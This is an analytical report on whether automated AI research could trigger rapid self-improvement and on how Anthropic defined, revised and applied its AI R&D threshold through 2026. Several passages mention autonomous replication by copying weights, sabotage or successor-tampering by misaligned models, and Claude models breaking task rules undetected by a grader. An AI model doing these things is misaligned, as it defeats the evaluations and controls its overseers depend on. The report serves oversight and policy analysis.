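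In fields from farming to chipmaking, steady progress has required ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms, including a 2025 study by Eth and Davidson, show the same pattern. AI progress could still accelerate because better AI, unlike better seeds, might do the research that leads to further improvements. Eth and Davidson argued that once AI can do all AI research, the extra workforce could outweigh the growing difficulty and cause a "software intelligence explosion" without new hardware. Davidson and Houlden simulated this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Besides *r*, they had to estimate how large the first jump in pace would be, how far software is from its limits, and how much productivity is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

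*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent version of the argument. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper first estimates the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher equivalents. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than present models do.

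For *r*, they use Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates, which are based on the history of three subfields of AI. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop fades.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast software would improve if the central values held. In their model, software efficiency *A* improves at a rate of *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is the amount of research labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much a larger workforce raises the pace at any given moment. The ratio λ/β is *r*. With full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Ho and Whitfill's estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At those values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5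 months, in line with recent progress, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, efficiency is doubling more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The 17 months depend heavily on λ, and 1.40 is an odd value for it. It implies that doubling the workforce overnight would multiply the pace by 2.6, yet Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort and the difficulty of working in parallel among the things that hold research back. If λ is instead 0.5, so that doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by 1.4, and β is adjusted to keep *r* the same, the equations give about 44 months. Progress still accelerates, but a government would have nearly four years to respond instead of a year and a half.

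The estimates of *r* have other weaknesses, most of which Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. They measured software progress by the compute needed to train a model, although the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the compute needed to run the model. They also left out most improvements made after initial training, and including these would raise *r*.

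The most serious problem is that computing power grew very rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. If researchers were responsible for only half the progress attributed to them, an *r* of 1.5 would become 0.75, and a loop that runs on labour alone would fade.

### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce chips

Researchers usually need experiments to show that a new AI idea works, and experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. A software-only loop adds millions of automated researchers but no chips, so its strength depends on how much those researchers could do with existing chips.

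At one extreme, labour and computing power are complements, so extra researchers add nothing once the available computing power is fully used, just as extra drivers move no more freight once every lorry has a driver. At the other extreme, they are good substitutes, and a larger or cleverer workforce could make more progress with the same computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, finding bugs before a run starts, stopping unpromising runs early and learning more from each result.

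In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well computing can substitute for labour. They used changes in the price of labour relative to computing. If companies use much more computing and fewer people when computing gets cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Whether automating AI research would speed up AI progress depends largely on how big an experiment has to be. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 trial runs a month, each 1% of the size of its largest training run. If trials can stay small while the main run grows, better algorithms reduce the compute each trial needs, so the company can run more of them. But if a trial is informative only at 1% of the main run's scale, doubling the efficiency of training doubles the effective scale of both the main run and the trials, and the company can still run only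 100 trials. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is not possible in the second case.

Small experiments can mislead because some improvements help little in a small model but a great deal in a large one. An important example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But researchers already use very small runs to predict the performance of much larger ones, and an automated workforce could try to improve those predictions. It could also look for improvements that need few experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed.

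The same dependence on scale causes a second difficulty. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. If the number of chips stops growing, capabilities eventually stop improving too, however good the algorithms become. They also give a reason to doubt that history settles the matter. Companies have expected more chips every year, so they have had a strong incentive to look for methods that work at large scale. Researchers who expected the number of chips to stay the same might have found different methods.

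A company could get better evidence by assigning its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, though that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would help almost as much as doubling both, computing power is not much of a bottleneck. Nobody outside the companies can run either study. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures and is insufficient for forecasting.

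In practice, companies will keep buying chips. More capable models earn more money and attract more investors, which pays for more computing power. This wider loop could relieve the shortage, but only as fast as new facilities can be built. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Data may be another limit. According to one estimate that Chan and colleagues use, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models have partly overcome this limit by generating their own attempts and learning from those a computer can check. This approach works to some extent for AI research but mostly not for biology. Automating AI research might therefore produce what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow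 acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at research on algorithms and other easily checked work while its other abilities improve at an ordinary pace.

Time may be the hardest limit to remove. A large training run can take three months or more, and a model cannot help build its successor until it has been trained. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because the time for each cycle of AI improving AI must shrink rapidly towards zero. If a cycle can never take less than a month, there can be at most twelve a year, however capable the researchers are. Ord also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so progress could still be dangerously fast even if the most extreme case is ruled out. Developers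 can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but nobody knows how far this approach can go.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

The discussion so far concerns a future in which AI can do all AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They test for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI is enough to speed up its own progress without more people, chips or other outside inputs. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, so the two papers' conclusions can appear to conflict when they concern different questions.

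The estimate multiplies three quantities:

1. How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1.
2. How much models improve when algorithms do. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
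3. How much research effort increases when models improve. This is the one that nobody has measured properly.

For the loop to sustain itself, the 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, which means each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

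Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate of the real figure. Models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period. If Anthropic's researchers really had become four times as productive by the end of it, their productivity would have risen by about 9% per point. Since this is below 15%, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops "are not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", although they appear to be getting stronger.

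Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model. With that figure, the same formula gives a requirement of about 7% a point, which a 9% gain would meet. Other changes make the requirement harder to meet. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high, and a doubling of productivity over the same 16 points would be a gain of only about 4% a point. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If so, each unit of effort is producing less, and the requirement rises.

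An average over 16 points also hides any change during the period. If AI helped researchers little at the start and a lot by the end, the latest points could be worth far more than 9% each. The faster growth that METR found in Anthropic's benchmark scores is consistent with this. But faster progress isn't necessarily self-sustaining. To show that it is, a company would have to hold its staff and chips constant and see the pace keep rising, and no leading company is going to try that.

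In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors were more cautious about the numbers, describing the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, and did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed, but they expect the gap to narrow, mainly because AI is taking over more of the work.

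The evidence suggests, though not decisively, that a self-sustaining loop had not begun by mid-2026. It is a much weaker guide to what would follow full automation. The central estimates of *r* favour acceleration if chips don't matter much, but that assumption is the least supported part of the argument.

### How strong a loop the threshold requires

Developers can adopt a threshold before this dispute is settled. An if-then commitment requires little of a developer until its condition is met, so a substantial chance of a fast feedback loop is enough to justify one. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Those forecasts predate the rapid automation of 2026. Even 8% would be a high probability for an event that could make weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control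 urgent concerns at the same time.

How confident a developer needs to be that automation would speed up AI progress depends on what the commitment requires. Better security and closer monitoring of the models that do research are worthwhile even if a speed-up is quite unlikely. A long pause is a much bigger sacrifice and would need a stronger case, particularly if competitors carried on.

A loop can be dangerous even if it doesn't sustain itself. Suppose that in the table's fading case, with *r* at 0.5, full automation makes research ten times faster on the first day. The pace then declines steadily, returning to its pre-automation level once software efficiency has improved tenfold. That improvement would take about 15 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, but here it takes about six. The tenfold jump is an invented figure, and scarce chips might prevent anything like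 it. But a developer in that position would have to make more than a year's worth of safety decisions in half a year, even if it knew the loop would soon fade. As Ord points out, what matters is how fast capabilities grow relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond.

Waiting for proof that AI progress is accelerating would use up much of the time available to act. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the first two of nine doublings in software efficiency take about eight months, and the last two take little more than one month. A developer that needed six months of benchmark scores to confirm the acceleration would do so in time to act only if it started tracking them at the very beginning.

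A threshold defined by faster AI progress largely corrects for overestimating how strongly automated research feeds back into that progress, because a developer doesn't have to adopt the safeguards if progress barely speeds up. A threshold defined by AI substituting for human researchers can require safeguards even if this feedback loop is weak. The case for them would then have to rest on Karnofsky's other reasons for singling out AI research.

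## Anthropic's definition and its revisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's threshold now combines a substitution condition with an acceleration condition, neither of which was in the original version. The company defines the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on how it manages catastrophic risks. It revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and five of those revisions changed the threshold.

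| Version | What crosses the line | Security attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Early signs of autonomous replication | ASL-3 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher, or dramatic acceleration | Possibly ASL-4 or higher |
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: automating an entry-level researcher. AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration | ASL-3 for AI R&D-4, at least ASL-4 for AI R&D-5 |
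| 3.0, February 2026 | Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams | About SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or doubling the rate of progress expected without AI | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same replacement, or doubling both the rate expected without AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it | As in 3.0 |

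ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a numbered set of safeguards. SL4 is the second highest of five security levels described by RAND, an American research institute. A company at SL4 should be able to stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

### Replication as the original line

Version 1.0 had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic instead watched for autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a model to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. A model that succeeded half the time on a set of tasks would count as showing early signs of this ability and would need ASL-3 safeguards. The tasks were meant to take an expert two to eight hours.

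Replication and research need different skills. To replicate, a model might have to copy its own weights, rent and pay for a server, and restart itself. It could do this without being able to work out how to train a better model. A system that could replace a research team might have no opportunity or tendency to escape.

The tests caused problems within a year. Anthropic replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with others that it thought gave stronger evidence, but later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning roughly that tests should give warning before a model trained with six times as much effective compute could acquire the dangerous ability. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer, and it conceded that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

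### October 2024: a line for AI research

Version 2.0 reduced replication from a threshold to a checkpoint. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not automatically have to apply them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the company had chosen replication to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that replication, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3.

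A model could cross the new AI research threshold in either of two ways. One was to "fully automate" the job of a junior, "remote-only" researcher at the company. The other was to make effective compute grow much faster, which Anthropic called "dramatic acceleration". "Remote-only" limited the comparison to work done through a computer, and "fully" set a high standard, since an AI that did 95% of a junior researcher's job would still fall short.

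Anthropic gave two reasons for adding the threshold. A model's ability to do AI research could lead to rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced the company's capacity to evaluate them, and it might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. Karnofsky made much the same case for his tripwire two months later.

Version 2.0 also shifted the burden of proof. Under version 1.0, a model crossed the threshold by passing specified tests. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* from the ASL period allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. Uncertainty about a model's abilities could therefore be enough to oblige Anthropic to act, which became important once the company's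 tests stopped giving clear answers.

### March 2025: two levels

The two alternatives in version 2.0 described very different degrees of danger. An AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job may make a research team somewhat faster, but one that doubles the pace of the field could bring several other dangers forward at once. Version 2.1 separated them into AI R&D-4, for the entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said it did this to clarify which abilities would require safeguards beyond ASL-3.

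AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and a published argument about the risks from misaligned models. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to prevent states from stealing the weights. In a revision two months later, Anthropic explained that AI R&D-4 needed less protection against theft because the main danger at that level was a model sabotaging the company while working inside it, which generally didn't involve stolen weights.

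Version 2.1 also defined dramatic acceleration numerically. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown by an average factor of about 35 per year between 2018 and 2024. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if two years of such growth happened in one, a factor of 35 × 35, or more than 1,000.

### February and April 2026: a single, higher line

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both AI R&D levels with a single threshold.

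The new threshold covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Examples include energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic has in effect adopted Karnofsky's proxy and tests only for AI research, because this work probably suits AI's current strengths and is easier to assess. The company also expects that if AI research accelerates, the other threats will quickly follow.

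Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the full working definition. Models meet the substitution condition if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify. Karnofsky required roughly equal total costs, so Anthropic's condition is easier to meet on cost. Unlike Karnofsky, Anthropic does not specify whether the computing power used in experiments counts towards the cost.

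Anthropic soon had to revise the acceleration condition. Version 3.0 described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of improvement. It also dropped the fixed historical period and began comparing actual progress with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. The company called the edits mostly clarifications, though it described some of the changes to this threshold as substantive in its changelog.

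### What doubled progress means in numbers

In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one. Because growth multiplies, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in that year, not 18.

AI research mostly improves algorithms, while the supply of chips depends on factories and money. If computing power still grows only 3-fold in the year, algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach the total of 81. At the normal rate of 3-fold a year, that would take three years, so AI must triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate.

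How much AI must contribute depends on how much of normal progress comes from computing power. If computing power accounts for a share *s* of normal progress, measured in doublings, and keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must become 1 + 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. The table applies this formula to three ways of reaching the same ninefold gain in one year.

| Normal growth in computing power | Normal growth in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithmic growth needed for 81 times | Required speed-up in algorithmic progress |
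|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 times | 40.5 times | 2.5-fold |
| 3 times | 3 times | 27 times | 3-fold |
| 4.5 times | 2 times | 18 times | 4.2-fold |

A company that has relied heavily on buying chips therefore needs a larger contribution from AI to reach the threshold than one that has relied on ideas.

The example also shows why the ambiguity in version 3.0 mattered. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity and algorithmic progress doubles with it. Algorithms then improve ninefold in a year and effective compute grows 27-fold, so overall progress is only one and a half times as fast as normal. Doubling productivity may not even double algorithmic progress. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, tripling the pace of research takes 2.2 times as much research labour if λ is 1.40, and nine times as much if λ is 0.5. Those figures would be higher if the model accounted for the growing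 difficulty of finding new ideas.

The ninefold yearly figure is an illustration, not Anthropic's estimate of its actual progress. Its earlier estimate of 35-fold a year would imply a much higher bar, but Anthropic has not replaced that estimate with the ninefold figure, so the difference between them is not evidence that it lowered its standard.

### July 2026: steady progress that would have slowed

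Version 3.4 added a second comparison. Progress must now be twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also twice the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models.

The change matters when progress without AI is slowing down. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, but chips become scarce and the easy improvements run out. Growth would fall to threefold a year without AI, but AI makes up the difference and keeps it at ninefold.

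Under version 3.1, the baseline is the threefold yearly progress that Anthropic would expect without AI. A ninefold gain in one year equals two years at that rate, so progress has doubled and this part of the test is met. Under version 3.4, progress must also be double the old ninefold rate, which means 81-fold a year, so the threshold is not crossed.

Anthropic explains that it wants to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". If AI is only offsetting a slowdown, there may be good reason to expect the trend to stay level. In July, Anthropic also made a smaller change to the same sentence, which now requires that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The April version required only that it "could".

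The July rule is a sensible way to judge whether a feedback loop is running away. If a developer's models improve at the usual pace, the developer and everyone else have the usual amount of time to test them. The rule also relies less on guesswork, because the pace at which earlier models improved is at least partly documented, whereas nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without Claude.

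If the slowdown ended, the danger would not necessarily appear at once either. In this example, AI multiplies annual growth by 3. If growth without AI returned to 9 times a year and AI's contribution stayed the same, effective compute would grow 27 times in a year, well short of the 81 required. The outcome would be much worse if AI's contribution were growing quickly and the slowdown had hidden that growth.

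The rule is a poor measure of how much of the research AI is doing. In the example, AI already accounts for half of the progress, measured in doublings. If growth without AI fell to zero and AI made up the whole difference, progress would still be 9 times a year. The acceleration condition would still not be met, even though the company would depend on AI for nearly all its improvement. A misaligned model would have as many chances to tamper with its successors as in a company progressing twice as fast.

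The substitution condition should cover this case, but it applies only when AI can replace the entire research staff. A company could meet neither condition if AI did most of its research but a few people still made essential decisions. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings partly covers this gap. The July change is reasonable as long as Anthropic takes that threshold seriously.

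### Why the threshold is hard to apply

Anthropic conceded in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something the company can measure. Several of the difficulties remain in the current wording.

Anthropic must decide when AI began to contribute significantly to its research, because only earlier progress counts towards the historical baseline. According to Zinner, the company said in its August risk report that it was fairly confident factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, but that its models were a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If the older rate was 9 times a year and the faster one 15, counting the faster period as progress without AI would raise the threshold from 81 times a year to 225, so Anthropic's judgement about a few months could determine whether it has crossed the threshold.

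The unit of measurement is also unclear, because the threshold refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities" but the worked example uses effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer one way to connect the two, estimating that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If doubling computing power adds the same, a year of ninefold growth in effective compute would add about 14 points, and a year of 81-fold growth about 28. That would give Anthropic a fairly simple test. But the relationship may not hold for more capable models, and a company could get a different answer by choosing other benchmarks.

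It need only be "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff or more chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. This low standard of proof is appropriate for a warning, but it means that people with the same data can disagree. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached her verdict from METR's published findings alone, four days before the company's announcement.

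Benchmark scores also arrive late, since they reflect research done months earlier. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for them, because the condition requires it only to "observe or expect" doubled progress. It relied on expectation in November, when it based its announcement on future models. But outsiders can examine past scores more easily than a company's private forecasts. Anthropic also has reason to be cautious about its ability to notice a change. Zinner reports that on 2 November it added to its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

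The job described in the substitution condition keeps shifting towards whatever AI still does badly. If Anthropic compares AI with the jobs its staff hold today, AI might automate everything they did in 2024 and still not meet the condition. Anthropic could fix this by comparing AI with a written list of research tasks from a particular year, but the policy doesn't include one.

### What follows from crossing the line

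Under version 2.1, a model that crossed a threshold required a particular set of safeguards. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends to the industry, and the stricter demands are in the recommendations.

Anthropic thinks a developer past this threshold should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not do catastrophic harm by using its models or stealing their weights. This would probably require security of about SL4. The developer should also be able to show that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not misuse the models, and it should make a further argument covering misaligned AI. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

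Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious research projects on security, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Pursuing a goal is a weaker obligation than having the safeguard in place, and Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, not hard commitments.

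Anthropic promises to delay in two cases. If it has a model past the threshold, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at this level have strong safeguards, it will delay as needed to match those safeguards. Neither promise applies if a competitor without strong safeguards is close behind.

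The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November does not depend on the threshold. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. A fixed wait is crude, but Anthropic can apply it without first settling any argument about baselines.

### Whether Anthropic moved the line

In October 2024, an AI would have crossed Anthropic's threshold if it could replace one junior researcher. By April 2026, it had to be able to replace every research scientist and engineer or double the rate of progress. The obvious criticism is that Anthropic raised the threshold because its models were about to cross it.

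The timing supports this. Anthropic removed the entry-level line two weeks after admitting it was struggling to rule out a crossing. It tightened the acceleration condition on 8 July, a week before the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. Anthropic had also made the consequences of crossing less binding in February. A company that wanted to avoid burdensome obligations would have had good reason to make each of these changes.

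Karnofsky had set his tripwire at the work of a whole research team more than a year before version 3, so he did not choose the higher threshold because models were about to reach a lower one. He also had reason to set it there, since AI that can do only a new recruit's job is unlikely to cause damage on the scale his criteria required. A company might automate that job and still depend on experienced people for every important decision.

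Karnofsky has ties to Anthropic and is not a neutral source, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting him. The dangers of a feedback loop come from much faster progress or the replacement of whole teams, and Anthropic's current conditions describe these better than the old entry-level condition did.

Anthropic can also point out that it has always described the policy as a living document, and that version 3 covers the main concern of AI R&D-4, sabotage by models inside the company, under a separate threshold. That threshold depends on how much a company relies on its models and what they have access to, so AI can cross it without being able to replace any researcher. Anthropic also declared the AI research threshold met in November 2026, under the strictest wording it had used, which would be odd if the revisions were meant to avoid ever crossing it.

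These replies justify adding the higher threshold much better than they justify deleting the lower one. Version 2.1 had both. Anthropic could have kept AI R&D-4 as an early warning with modest requirements, and announced that it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed it. The policy allows that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. The entry-level threshold was hard to measure by 2026, but so is its replacement. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, the public lost a marker between AI that helps with research and AI that transforms it, around the time models were passing through that range.

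The same issue may soon come up again. On 6 November, Cotra still described the July text as the latest version, and UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, and no outsider has to agree. The company can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Anthropic could make any further change much easier to trust by also publishing whether its current models would have crossed the old threshold.

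## How Anthropic judged whether its models had crossed

From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Mythos 5.2 a year later, Anthropic kept concluding that its newest model had not crossed the AI research threshold. It gave its reasons in system cards, the testing reports that accompany each release. The conclusion was probably right for the early models, but the evidence for it weakened as the models improved. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic could no longer settle the question with tests, and its judgement depended on its staff's opinions and on why progress had sped up.

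For Opus 4.5, the Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote a report, which a separate team criticised. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy then made the decision. The testers tried several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests, and used the best score any version achieved, which reduces the risk of underrating a model. Anthropic also consulted outside experts, but both decision-makers worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

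Anthropic judged Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 against its old threshold, full automation of an entry-level researcher's job. From Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 onwards, it used a higher threshold, which requires AI to replace the whole research staff or double the rate of progress.

### Tests that models were expected to fail

In its early determinations, Anthropic gave a model tasks that a junior researcher should be able to do. If the model failed, it couldn't do the job, so Anthropic could conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold. A pass meant only that the model needed closer examination.

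In one group of tasks, the model has to improve machine-learning code. The kernels task is to speed up a low-level program that does heavy arithmetic for AI. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about an hour to make this program four times faster and about eight hours to make it 200 times faster, and it set the threshold at a 100-fold speedup. Opus 4.5's best result was a 252-fold speedup. In another task, it made code for training a small model 16.5 times faster, well above the fourfold human benchmark.

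The other group consists mostly of scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The company combined the results into a weighted average and was confident that any model scoring below 0.6 had not crossed the threshold, but Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

Opus 4.5 still failed some tasks. One was to write a compiler for an unusual programming language, which is a program that translates code in that language into a form a computer can run. The model passed 69% of the harder checks, short of the required 90%, which Anthropic thought would take a person 40 hours to reach.

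Some high scores were also misleading. In two other versions of the kernels task, Anthropic's testing software kept prompting the model to look for further improvements. Recent Claude models often responded by breaking the rules in ways the automatic grader did not catch. The scores therefore reflected both skill and willingness to ignore instructions, so Anthropic stopped treating them as reliable.

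Anthropic accepted that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which it considered the threshold ruled out. Its remaining argument that the model had not crossed was that the benchmark tasks take hours, while a junior researcher has to stay on course for weeks, work with colleagues and understand what the organisation needs. That argument is good and consistent with the tests' original purpose, since Anthropic had never claimed that passing them would prove a model could do the job. But the company had no test that lasted for weeks, so it needed another way to find out whether the model lacked these abilities.

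### Asking the staff

To judge whether Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours evaluating the model on their own research work. Under the company's rule for interpreting the answers, it would rule out that the model had crossed the threshold if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

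Opus 4.5 met both requirements. None of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold, although two, with significant caveats, described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. The median estimate was a doubling of productivity.

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6, deliberately including some who were not heavy users. It asked whether three months of work on the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own) would probably make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

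Some of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In the published result, none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

| Model | Best kernel speed-up | Training-code speed-up | Staff who thought it could replace an entry-level researcher |
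|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 252 times | 16.5 times | 0 of 18 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 427 times | 34 times | 0 of 16, after 5 reconsidered |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 399 times | 52 times | 1 of 18 |

The survey results depend heavily on whom Anthropic asks. The average estimated productivity boost fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, although the newer model was better at most things. The estimate probably fell because the second survey included fewer enthusiasts.

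The kernel scores also depend on the scaffold. Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup only with an experimental scaffold. With the standard one, its best result was 190-fold, lower than its predecessor's. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed that mark with only one of the two scaffolds. The company took this as a sign that its tools might be limiting the model.

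METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Opus 4.6, criticizes the survey in detail. The most cautious answer staff could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would therefore have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it impossible. The form also described the survey as a way of ruling the threshold in or out, and its questions covered abilities "we don't expect to see". This wording might have nudged people towards a low estimate.

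METR also thought the follow-up conversations could have biased the result, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no particular reason to think anyone had been pressured. But one of the five had never directly answered the question about the threshold, so an accurate summary would have been fifteen people below 50% and one unclear.

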